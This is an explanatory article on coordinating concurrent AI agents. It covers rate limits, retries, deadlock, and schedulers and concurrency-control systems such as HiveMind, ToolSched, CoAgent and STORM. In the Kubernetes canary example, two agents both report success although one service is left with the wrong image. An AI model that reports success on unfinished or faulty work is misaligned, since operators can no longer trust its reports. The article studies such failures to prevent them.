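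The table also leaves out the work the carrier does to refuse a call. If a refusal took a tenth of the work of serving a call, 300 refusals would use up half the carrier's capacity for a minute. The carrier would then serve fewer calls, which would lead to more retries, and the overload could continue after the rush ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. To avoid it, *Control and limit retry calls*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, recommends limiting the number of retries or the total time spent on them.

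### Admission limits and queues

The shop can send all its agents' calls through one gateway with an admission limit, which caps how many calls may be in progress at once. This protects the carrier, but if the gateway refuses calls when it is full, the agents that retry most often get the most calls through.

A queue stores the extra calls and releases them in order of arrival, so agents don't have to resend them. *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford student project by Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De, compared a queue with independent retries. They ran 30 research jobs at once, each making 11 calls to a small OpenAI model: a plan, five parallel analyses, a draft, three parallel reviews and a final version. With a limit of 20 requests a minute, independent retries led to 1,798 throttled attempts, while a queue led to about 300.

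However, a queue doesn't add capacity. In the carrier example, the queue would hold 300 calls after five minutes, and a call that joined then would wait another five minutes. Small calls can also get stuck behind a large one that exceeds the remaining allowance. In the Stanford test, when jobs arrived in bursts, they took an average of 648 seconds with the queue and 601 seconds with independent retries, despite the additional throttling.

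### Backoff and adaptive limits

If the shop can't put a gateway in front of the carrier, each agent's harness can wait longer after every refusal. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, use this formula for the delay after refusal *k*, counting from zero:

*d*ₖ = min(*d*(max), *d*(base) × 2ᵏ + random amount from 0 to *d*(base))

With a base of one second, the delays are 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 8–9 seconds, and so on up to the maximum. The random part of each delay spreads out the retries of agents that were refused at the same moment. Without it, they would all retry together and overload the service again.

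Backoff most disadvantages agents that have already been refused several times, because a newcomer can take a free place while they wait. If the harness also limits retries, some jobs will fail. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a quota that shrinks with each retry and grows again when requests succeed, so there are fewer retries when most calls are failing. Retries of a write such as `issue_refund` must keep the original idempotency key.

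The harness can also use refusals to estimate how congested a service is and schedule its retries accordingly. In *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025) had each client do this. In emulations with up to 100 clients, it reduced refusals by up to 97.3% compared with exponential backoff, but jobs took modestly longer.

Another method adjusts the number of calls in progress. It comes from TCP, the protocol that controls most traffic on the internet, and is known as additive increase with multiplicative decrease. If *c* is the current limit, then

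*c*(new) = *c* + *α* if calls are fast enough

*c*(new) = *c* × *β* if calls are too slow or one fails

Agyemang and colleagues set both *α* and *β* to 0.5 by default, so a limit of 8 drops to 4 after a failed call and needs eight good intervals to return to 8. The large cuts let an overloaded service recover quickly, and the small increases test how much it can handle. After a brief fault, though, every agent waits while some of the service's capacity goes unused. If each agent adjusts its own limit, an agent that ignores the rule gets more than its share.

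### Budgets and priorities

A budget prevents one agent from using up everyone's allowance. With six agents and 60 calls a minute, the shop could give each agent 10. An agent with an unusually long task would then have to wait or stop, even if the others weren't using their share. HiveMind, Agyemang and colleagues' system, limits the tokens each agent may use. It warns an agent at 85% of its limit, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it.

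Priorities let the shop decide which work should wait. It could serve agents chatting with customers before those preparing a monthly report. AWS's *Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends separate computing resources for each priority level, and suggests denying tools to low-priority agents when capacity runs short. If urgent work keeps arriving, the report agents may never finish.

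Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave priority to jobs that were close to completing a stage. If a job has *n* unfinished calls, each has priority 1/*n*. When a job starts five analyses, each has priority 0.2, and when only one is left, it has priority 1. The last call gets the highest priority because the job can't continue until it finishes. The table shows the times in seconds. The last two columns give the time within which 95% of the jobs finished.

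| Limit and arrivals | Average, queue | Average, priority | 95%, queue | 95%, priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, steady | 729 | 479 | 831 | 828 |
| Requests, bursts | 648 | 421 | 800 | 710 |
| Tokens, steady | 826 | 647 | 1,114 | 1,085 |
| Tokens, bursts | 720 | 594 | 954 | 1,000 |

The average job finished much sooner, but the slowest jobs gained little, and in one case they took longer. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences could be due to chance. In a later test with 200 jobs and OpenAI's normal limits, priorities reduced the average time by 15% when jobs arrived in bursts. When jobs arrived steadily every quarter of a second, there was hardly any queue to reorder, and the average time was 5% longer.

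Yalcinkaya and colleagues also tried letting smaller calls go ahead of a large one that seemed to exceed the token allowance. With steady arrivals and a tight token limit, this made jobs take 44% longer than they did with priorities alone. The scheduler overestimated token use by about 31%, so it held back important calls that would have fit.

### How HiveMind schedules calls

HiveMind is a proxy, a program that receives the agents' calls and forwards them to the service. Agyemang and colleagues built it for calls to language models, whose providers limit requests and tokens per minute, but a proxy for `check_shipment` could work the same way. The agents' code doesn't have to change. A call is handled as follows:

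1. HiveMind holds the call until the number in progress is below the current limit. It can order waiting tasks by priority, then by estimated token cost, then by age.
2. It checks how many requests and tokens the agents have used in the last minute, along with any information from the provider about the remaining allowance. If too little remains, the call waits.
3. It forwards the call. If the provider refuses it or the connection breaks, HiveMind backs off and retries. The agent only notices a slower reply.
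4. It raises or lowers the limit on calls in progress according to the provider's speed and errors. If at least half of the last 20 calls failed, it refuses all new calls for 10 seconds and then lets one through as a test.

Agyemang and colleagues began the project after starting 11 programming agents that shared one account. Three agents stopped after connection failures, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers claim that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they don't report trying it.

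HiveMind was tested on a simulated service with simulated agents. Each agent made a series of calls and stopped at the first error it couldn't recover from. In the baseline, the same agents called the service directly.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Added faults | Failed, direct | Failed, HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
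| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 60 | Sudden delays | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% of calls | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% of calls | 100% | 10% |

The baseline is weak because many agents' software already retries refused calls. Agyemang and colleagues argue that independent retries would arrive together and trigger the limit again, but they didn't test agents with randomised backoff.

HiveMind was also tested with parts switched off, in the 11-agent scenario. Without retries, seven agents failed. With only the limit on calls in progress switched on, nine failed. Removing either that limit or the tracking of the provider's allowance made no difference, because the other parts compensated. The complete system lost no agents in this test but two in the main one (the 18% in the table), so a difference of one or two agents means little, and the evidence is strongest for retries.

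In the only tests with real models, ten agents used models running on a local server. In an early run, one agent failed when a server disconnected, so Agyemang and colleagues added that error to the ones HiveMind retries. In later runs, no agent failed with or without HiveMind. Local servers queue requests themselves, so the agents never overloaded them. These tests show that HiveMind adds less than 3 milliseconds per request, but not that it prevents failures at a commercial provider.

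### How ToolSched shares a computer

When several agents run commands on one computer, developers often put each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. An agent normally can't see the agents in other containers. If a command fails because another agent has used up the computer's memory, the agent that ran it doesn't know the cause and may keep retrying, which makes the shortage worse.

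In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an MCP server that receives commands from all the agents and decides when to run each one. With every command, the agent has to estimate the memory, processor time and disk traffic required and say whether the command is idempotent.

ToolSched treats memory differently from the other resources, because a command without enough memory fails, while one that is short of processor time only runs more slowly. It goes through the queue from the front and selects every command that fits in the remaining memory. It then starts the selected commands in order until their combined demand exceeds the available processor or disk capacity. The command that crosses this limit may still run, so a large job doesn't have to wait for an idle processor. The memory rule has no such exception, so a command that needs a lot of memory could wait a long time while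 smaller ones overtake it.

Agents' estimates are often far off, so ToolSched corrects them using past commands:

*D*(corrected) = *D* × geometric mean of *P*/*D* over the last 256 commands

Here *D* is the agent's estimate and *P* is the highest use that ToolSched measured. If recent commands typically used a fifth of the estimate, ToolSched reserves 100 MB for a command that the agent estimates will need 500 MB. This correction reduced the average error for memory from 420 MB to 43 MB.

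If the computer still runs out of memory, ToolSched stops the container with the highest value of

*V* = (*U* − *D*) / *T*

where *U* is the memory the command is using and *T* is how long it has been running. The formula targets commands that greatly exceed their estimate and have little work to lose. The command goes back into the queue with a higher estimate. If it isn't idempotent, ToolSched first restores the container's files from a copy made before the command ran. The copy doesn't cover anything outside the container, so if the command had already sent a payment request, restoring the files wouldn't cancel it.

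Zou and colleagues tested ToolSched on 75 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, using a computer with eight processor cores and only 4 GB of memory. They compared it with two alternatives. One started all the tasks at once, and the other reserved each task's peak needs for as long as the task ran.

| Method | Tasks completed | Total time | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
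| No scheduling | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 |
| Peak needs reserved | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 |

ToolSched took about as long as running without scheduling but completed 11 more tasks. It finished in less than half the time of the reservation method, because most commands in a task need far less than the task's peak. The copies added 0.05 seconds per command on average, and ToolSched had to restore a container for only 9 of 1,946 commands. Zou and colleagues haven't yet published results from repeated runs, so we don't know how much these times vary.

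They argue that agents can't distinguish a delayed command from a slow one. This is true of the model, which receives the same result either way. But a harness with a short time limit might treat the delay as a failure and send the command again.

### Deadlock over exclusive tools

The shop has one test machine and one card reader, and two agents each need both to test changes to the checkout page. Agent A reserves the test machine and then requests the card reader. Agent B has already reserved the card reader and is waiting for the test machine. If neither gives up what it has, they will wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

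*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) cites four conditions for deadlock that Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971. The conditions are that only one agent can use each tool at a time, agents keep their tools while they wait for other tools, nobody can take a tool away from them, and the agents wait for each other in a circle. Deadlock requires all four, so removing any one prevents it.

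Deadlock is a greater risk for language-model agents than for ordinary database programs, because agents may keep a resource reserved for minutes while the model generates text. In *CoAgent* (2026), a standard method of locking shared data led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial when agents competed for the same data.

### Timed leases and a fixed order

A timed lease gives an agent a tool for a limited period, such as ten minutes, and then another agent can take it. In the example, B's lease on the card reader runs out, so A can take the reader and finish. Leases also free a tool when the agent holding it crashes without releasing it.

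Slow agents are at a disadvantage because a lease may run out in the middle of a test. The agent may not notice and may keep sending commands while the next agent is using the machine. To prevent this, the machine can require a lease number with each command and reject old numbers. If two agents lose their leases at the same moment and retry in the same way, they can repeat the conflict indefinitely. A random delay before each retry makes this unlikely.

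A fixed order prevents the circle from forming. The shop numbers its exclusive tools and requires agents to reserve them in ascending order. If the test machine is 1 and the card reader is 2, both agents have to request the test machine first. A gets it, and B waits without holding the card reader.

This works for any number of agents and tools. Suppose that agents were waiting in a circle, and each held a tool that the previous agent wanted. Every agent would be waiting for a tool with a higher number than the one it held, so the numbers would have to satisfy

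*r*₁ < *r*₂ < … < *r*ₙ < *r*₁

which is impossible. The rule does require agents to know in advance which tools they will need. If an agent has the card reader and then discovers that it needs the test machine, it has to release the reader and start again. Agents may also have to reserve a tool long before they use it, which keeps others waiting.

### Language models as dining philosophers

The dining philosophers problem, from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a standard test of deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

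In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a language model play the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher could take the left or right fork, release its forks or wait. In some runs, all five chose at the same time. In others, they took turns and could see what had changed. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock, based on 20 or 30 runs per figure. The middle column covers runs in which philosophers could send their neighbours one short message per step.

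| Model | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, with messages | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | – | 0% |

When the philosophers acted simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than random choices did, though GPT-5.2's difference could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to reason alike and make the same move. In one run, all three philosophers decided to follow a "consistent order" and took their right fork first, which caused a deadlock. To prevent deadlock, a fixed order has to apply to the forks themselves, because each fork is on one philosopher's right and another's left. When Claude's philosophers took turns, they deadlocked for a different reason, often holding their forks and waiting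 until the run ended.

Letting the philosophers send one message per step didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.2 did worse with messages. Messages arrived one step late, after the sender had already acted, and the philosophers did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that longer discussions did help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. With three rounds of messages before each action, none of 20 runs deadlocked, but they used four to five times as many model calls. With five rounds, one run deadlocked.

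A rule in the prompt also prevented deadlock in all 20 runs, and it required no messages. Even-numbered philosophers had to take their right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers their left, which makes a full circle of waiting impossible. The group ate 0.73 meals per step, compared with 0.56 after three rounds of discussion, but the meals were less evenly distributed. Telling philosophers to wait at random also prevented deadlock, but the group ate only 0.28 meals per step. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%.

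In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the same researchers tested newer models that acted through tool calls. Five philosophers took turns for five rounds and couldn't send messages. Each model played 30 times.

| Model | Runs with deadlock | Average meals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
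| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |

GPT-5.4 deadlocked in about half its runs, whereas GPT-5.2 never did in the earlier study when five philosophers took turns. The prompts and run lengths differed, so this doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Mistral-Small rarely deadlocked, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored 0.83, almost as high as Claude's 0.87, because the scoring formula awarded a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. A shop that monitors its agents only for deadlocks could likewise overlook agents that finish no tests, so it should also count finished tests.

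## What happens when agents change the same data?

Suppose the customer with the missing lamp complains both in the shop's chat and by email, and a different agent handles each message. The shop allows a refund or a replacement, but not both. The chat agent sees that nobody has sent a replacement and decides to pay a refund. Meanwhile, the email agent sees that nobody has paid a refund and orders a new lamp. Each agent obeys the rule as far as it can tell, but the customer gets both the 40-dollar refund and a replacement.

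Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because neither call repeats the other. Queues don't help either, because both tools have capacity to spare.

### Stale reads and lost updates

A stale read happens when an agent reads a value and acts on it after another agent has changed it. Here, the chat agent has read that there is no replacement, which stops being true when the email agent orders one. A model is especially prone to this because the result of each call stays in its context as text, which doesn't change when the data does. According to *CoAgent*, the agent will keep relying on the old value until it reads the data again or receives a message about the change.

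A lost update occurs when one agent's write erases another's. Suppose a customer has 100 dollars of store credit. One agent has to add 40 dollars, and another has to deduct 30 for a purchase. Both read the balance as 100. The first writes 140, then the second writes 70. The balance should be 110, but the second write erased the 40-dollar addition, and neither agent gets an error message.

A tool can avoid the problem for sums by telling the database to add 40 rather than to set the balance to 140. The problem is harder to avoid with text. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, describes two agents that edit different functions in the same program file. If each agent saves the whole file, the later save overwrites the earlier agent's work.

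### Serializability

Database researchers judge such cases by whether the concurrent run is serializable, meaning that its outcome equals that of running the agents one after another in some order. For agents, *CoAgent* requires that every read return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and that the final data be what that order would have produced.

If the chat agent had run first, the email agent would have seen the refund and not sent a lamp. If the email agent had run first, the customer would have received only the lamp. Neither order produces both a refund and a lamp, so the run was not serializable. Serializability allows the result of either order, and it doesn't correct mistakes that an agent would also make alone.

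One way to test a run is to draw an arrow from agent *A* to agent *B* whenever

- *B* read a value that *A* had written,
- *B* overwrote a value that *A* had written, or
- *A* read a value that *B* later overwrote.

Each arrow means that *A* must come before *B* in the equivalent order. If the arrows form no cycle, the run is serializable. In the example, the chat agent checked for a replacement before the email agent ordered one, so an arrow leads from chat to email. The email agent checked for a refund before the chat agent paid it, so another arrow leads back and completes a cycle.

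### Why slow thinking causes conflicts

A language model takes seconds or minutes to reason, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can change the data many times between a slow agent's read and its write.

Suppose an agent reads *k* records, each of which changes at random *r* times an hour on average, and then takes *t* hours to act. The chance that at least one record has changed is

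*P* = 1 − e^(−*krt*)

If each record changes once an hour on average, an ordinary program that reads one record and writes 10 milliseconds later has about a 0.0003% risk that the record changed in between. For an agent that thinks for three minutes before writing, the risk is 4.9%. If the agent has read 20 records, the risk that at least one has changed is 63%. Agents tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole collection of program files before editing one.

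Most of these changes are harmless. For example, an agent that has read a log file can usually ignore a new line at the end. The formula therefore gives how often a strict rule against stale reads would interfere with an agent, and actual mistakes may be much rarer.

### A copied mistake on a live cluster

*CoAgent* describes a measured example on Kubernetes, a system that runs software on a cluster of computers. Kubernetes starts each service from an image, a packaged copy of its software. A faulty update had given three services of a hotel-booking application the wrong image, and one agent had to find and repair them all. Another agent had to prepare a canary for one of them, `geo`. A canary is an extra copy of a service that receives a small share of users so that problems show up early, and this one had to use the same image as `geo`.

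| Time | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The repair agent lists the services | It finds three to fix, and the canary doesn't exist yet |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads the image of `geo` | It gets the wrong image |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates the canary | The canary has the wrong image too |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services | The canary keeps the wrong image |

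Both agents reported success. The repair agent saw the canary in its final check but judged that it wasn't part of the incident. The canary triggered no alarm because it would not serve any users until the next release.

This result could not have occurred if either task had finished before the other started. If the repair had come first, the canary would have copied the right image. If the canary had come first, the repair agent would have found four services to fix.

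The two agents never wrote to the same object, since one changed existing services and the other created a new one. Some developers try to avoid conflicts by giving each agent its own area to write in. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, prompts the agents in a team to work on separate files. Separate areas prevent lost updates but not stale reads, because agents still read outside their own areas. The refund and the replacement could likewise be in separate databases.

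### Locks and optimistic control

Databases mostly enforce serializability in one of two ways. In two-phase locking, an agent must lock an item before using it. Several agents can hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other agents. Each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes.

In optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks and keep their changes in a private buffer. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether the data the agent read has since changed. If it hasn't, the system publishes the agent's changes. Otherwise the agent has to start again.

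*CoAgent* tests the canary case with both methods, its own system, and no coordination. For comparison, it also runs the agents one after the other.

| Method | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | Right |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Right |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Right |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Right |

With locks, the agents reached a deadlock after about 16 seconds. The canary agent held a read lock on `geo`, which the repair agent needed to change. The repair agent held a lock on the whole range of services, which blocked the canary agent from adding a service. The system stopped the canary agent and undid its work. After restarting, it had to wait again until the repair was complete. It spent about 21 seconds waiting in total, so running the agents concurrently saved no time.

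With optimistic control, both agents worked without interruption until the canary agent failed its final check. It had begun by surveying the whole cluster, so each of the three repairs counted as a conflict, though only the one to `geo` mattered. The agent discarded about 32 seconds of work and started over.

Changes to a live cluster also can't always wait in a buffer. An agent often has to start a service to find out whether it works, and other agents can see the service from then on.

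### How CoAgent coordinates agents

CoAgent is a layer of software between the agents and their tools. It lets agents work at the same time and tells them when a change may affect them. It follows four rules:

1. **Fixed order.** CoAgent gives every agent a rank at launch. The outcome has to match a run in which the agents worked one after another in order of rank.
2. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees the changes of lower-ranked agents made so far, but not those of higher-ranked ones, even if they have already happened.
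3. **One-way notices.** If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends the higher-ranked agent the new value before its next turn. The model then decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the steps that depended on the old value.
4. **Undo.** Writes normally take effect at once. If a lower-ranked agent's write arrives late, CoAgent can undo the writes that should have come after it and put them back in the right order.

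In the canary case, the repair agent ranked first. When it fixed `geo`, CoAgent notified the canary agent, which read the image again and corrected the canary with one command. The rest of the canary agent's work was still valid. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after the repair. The whole run took one second longer than the run without coordination and used 20% more tokens than running the agents one after the other.

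The opposite ranking would also have worked in principle. CoAgent would then have notified the repair agent of the new canary, and the repair agent would have had to fix four services.

Notices go in only one direction because agents that notified each other could keep correcting their values forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, and one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Working at the same time, both write 4. If each then learns of the other's change, both correct their value to 2, then to 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the lower-ranked agent sets *x* to 4 and is finished. The other learns that *x* is now 4, sets *y* to 2 and stops. This result is correct because running the first agent and then the second would produce the same values.

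The undo rule handles writes that build on old values. Suppose a customer has 100 dollars of credit. The first-ranked agent has to add 40 dollars, and the second has to add a 10% bonus, so the correct balance is (100 + 40) × 1.1 = 154 dollars. If the bonus arrives first, the balance rises to 110, and adding 40 would give 150. CoAgent instead removes the bonus, adds the 40 dollars and then applies the bonus to 140. Blind overwrites don't need an undo. If both agents set an order's status, the second-ranked agent's value should be the final one, so CoAgent records the first-ranked agent's late write without applying it.

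### Tools that can undo their writes

Undoing a write is often impossible after the fact because the write destroys the information needed to restore the data. CoAgent therefore requires an undo script for every reversible write before an agent can use the tool. Each such tool has three parts:

- **Prepare** saves whatever the undo will need. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, this part copies its structure and contents.
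- **Execute** makes the change.
- **Reverse** restores the earlier state.

This is compensation, prepared in advance. CoAgent deletes the saved copies when the agent's work becomes final.

An agent may also have to read data as it was before a higher-ranked agent changed it. CoAgent keeps old versions of data that is easy to copy, such as files. For something like a list of running programs, it records the result after every change. If neither is practical, it temporarily undoes the later writes, runs the read on the live system and notifies the agents whose work it undid.

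Payments and emails cannot be undone, so CoAgent, like Atomix, holds them back. CoAgent does so until every lower-ranked agent has finished. This would limit its use for the refund agent, whose only two writes are a payment and an email. If 50 refund agents were ranked together, the last would have to wait for the other 49 to finish before it could pay. The shop would do better to rank agents together only when they work on the same customer's order.

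Writing three-part tools for a whole cluster would take developers a long time, so CoAgent includes a model-based agent that writes them on request. This agent may inspect the cluster but not change it. Over 71 repair tasks, it built 25 tools, 12 of which made changes that could be undone. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, while an agent with an ordinary command line solved 45. The tasks were not designed to conflict, so this result shows that the tools were useful but doesn't test how well CoAgent coordinates agents.

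### Results on ten workloads

The researchers tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, a set of repair tasks on a live cluster. For each task, they wrote a second one that would conflict with it and listed the final states that running the two one after the other could produce. They ran each pair ten times per method with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model.

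| Method | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Higher |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locks and optimistic control were correct much more often, but deadlocks and restarts (an average of 0.95 restarts per trial under optimistic control) used up nearly all the time that concurrency could have saved. CoAgent came within 5% of serial correctness and kept most of the speedup from concurrency.

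In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered, which accounts for the difference from serial running. With so few trials, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The researchers expect stronger models to do better, but they tested only this model on the conflicting pairs.

The 13% doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs that would conflict. Each test also involved only two agents. With dozens of agents, each one could receive many more notices and would have more chances to misjudge one.

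CoAgent's proof of serializability also assumes that every tool declares what it reads and writes. On a cluster, one command can set off other changes, and if the declaration leaves these out, the affected agents won't be notified. The proof also assumes that every change passes through CoAgent, but an employee who edited the cluster directly could still make an agent's information stale. Finally, it assumes that a notified agent always recognises what it needs to repair, which the agents failed to do in those five trials.

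The guarantee also applies only after all the agents have finished and handled their notices. Until then, the live data may be wrong. For example, the canary's settings named the wrong image for several seconds, which did no harm because no copy of the canary was running yet.

### Private copies of the data

Programming agents can avoid interfering with each other by working on private copies of the code. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested this with a system called CAID. A manager agent works out how the parts of a program depend on each other and divides the work among several engineer agents. Each engineer edits its own copy and runs the tests. The manager then merges the result into the main version with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. If the changes conflict, the engineer that submitted them has to resolve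 the conflict.

The researchers compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one copy. In the shared version, the manager told the engineers to keep to different files. These are the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Benchmark | One agent | Team, shared copy | Team, isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite (writing software libraries) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

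On PaperBench, a team that shared its files scored slightly lower than one agent, while a team whose agents worked in isolation scored six points higher than one agent. However, CAID cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite, where it also took more than twice as long. Merging and testing happen one after another, which uses up the time saved by working in parallel.

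How the work is divided can matter more than isolation. In two runs on the same library, CAID passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned an agent to a file that many tests depended on. Because runs can vary this much, a difference of a few percentage points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

A private copy also doesn't prevent stale reads. It becomes out of date as soon as another agent's work enters the main version, and the agent using the copy may not find out until it merges. Git detects when two agents have changed the same lines, but not when one has renamed a function that the other still calls by its old name. Tests may catch that error. Agents can't work on a private copy of a payment account or a running cluster.

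### Checking versions before a write

Agents can instead share one copy and have the system check each write. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, present STORM, which gives every file a version number that goes up with each change. STORM records the version of each file that an agent reads. It accepts the agent's next write only if

*v*(seen) = *v*(current), for every file the agent has read

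Otherwise STORM rejects the write and returns the target file's current content, along with a list of the other files that have changed, so the agent can revise its edit. This is a form of optimistic control, but after a conflict the agent has to redo only one write, not the whole task. After a rejection, STORM briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. Agents also leave code comments explaining what each part is for.

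The table shows the average share of tests passed per library on Commit0-Lite, with four engineers in each team.

| Model | One agent | Team, isolated copies | Team, STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did far better than isolated copies with every model, but it beat a single agent on this measure only with Claude. If every test counts equally, which gives large libraries more weight, STORM beat the single agent with all three models. With Qwen, for example, it passed 61.4% of all tests, compared with 34.0% for one agent. The benefit was greatest in large libraries whose files depend on each other.

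These results conflict with those of Geng and Neubig. In their test on Commit0-Lite, isolated copies scored 59.1% and a shared copy with instructions scored 56.1%. In the STORM study, the shared copy scored 65.4% and isolated copies 63.8%. The studies used different versions of Claude, and Commit0-Lite contains only 16 libraries, so these small differences don't show whether isolation helps. STORM's lead with Claude is too large to dismiss for these reasons, though the comments in the code may account for part of it.

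STORM can record reads because its agents open files through one tool. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tries to reconstruct what agents have read from their web requests. When an agent saves its work, S-Bus checks whether any record the agent fetched has since changed. Suppose one agent fetches a description of the project's database and writes a script for it, while another agent switches the project to a different kind of database. S-Bus would refuse the script, and the first agent would have to fetch the new description and revise the script.

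The main weakness is that a model can use information without fetching it again. In Khan's main test, only 26.1% of the records an agent used in a step appeared in that step's requests. Logging the whole session raises this share, but Khan estimates that it stays below 70%.

S-Bus was reliable for the reads it could detect. Khan compared it with two ordinary databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, in 472,750 attempts to save under heavy competition. The three systems rejected 427,308 attempts and allowed no conflicting writes. S-Bus was therefore no safer than the databases, but it doesn't require developers to declare what each agent reads.

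Preventing conflicts did not always improve the agents' work. When each agent had its own record to write, a model judged all the results coherent, whether or not the agents had worked from stale data. When all the agents wrote to the same text, the judge found contradictions in 100% of the results with S-Bus and 85.6% without it. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, even when they contradicted each other, while without it later writes erased some contributions.

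The shop could use a version check to prevent the customer from getting both a refund and a lamp. It would store both decisions in one order record and require each agent to reserve its chosen remedy there before acting. If both agents had read version 7, the first reservation would change the record to version 8, and the database would refuse the second. The second agent would then reread the record and find the first agent's reservation.

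### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication or coordination are really failures of concurrency control. For example, one agent announces a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. This has the same structure as a stale read. They limit the claim to agents whose shared data can change while they reason.

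They reclassify results from other studies to show that such failures are common. Two of their three figures come from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents must combine information divided among them. The third comes from MAST, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of why multi-agent systems fail.

| Failure in the original study | Share | Cause according to Yang and colleagues |
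|---|---|---|
| Agents answer too early (Silo-Bench) | 37.2% | No point at which agents must wait for each other |
| Agents give different answers (Silo-Bench) | 29.9% | Conflicting states |
| Agents are misaligned (MAST) | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent data |

Yang and colleagues add the two Silo-Bench percentages and report that the two problems make up 67.1% of failures. But the percentages are shares of all runs, about half of which succeeded, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. The published counts imply that between 61% and 91% of failed runs had at least one of the problems, so the correct figure could be higher than 67.1%. The range is wide because some runs with an early answer may have succeeded anyway.

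It is hard to tell whether concurrency caused these failures. In Silo-Bench, each agent receives a fixed part of the data, which no other agent can change. The agents act in rounds, and each message arrives at the start of the next round. In one run, an agent answered 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Its information was incomplete but not out of date. In another run, 100 agents calculated a single checksum from unchanging data and arrived at 12 different answers.

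A rule that made agents wait for all the data would prevent the early answers, so "missing synchronisation" describes that problem fairly. But locks and version checks would not have helped, because no agent had overwritten anything. The Silo-Bench paper itself attributes the failures to the agents' reasoning when they combine the data they have gathered. In 28.6% of runs, agents had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. The two papers explain the same runs differently, although three researchers worked on both.

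The MAST figure has a similar weakness. Misalignment between agents is a broad category, and Yang and colleagues don't count how many of these failures involved an agent acting on a value that another agent had changed.

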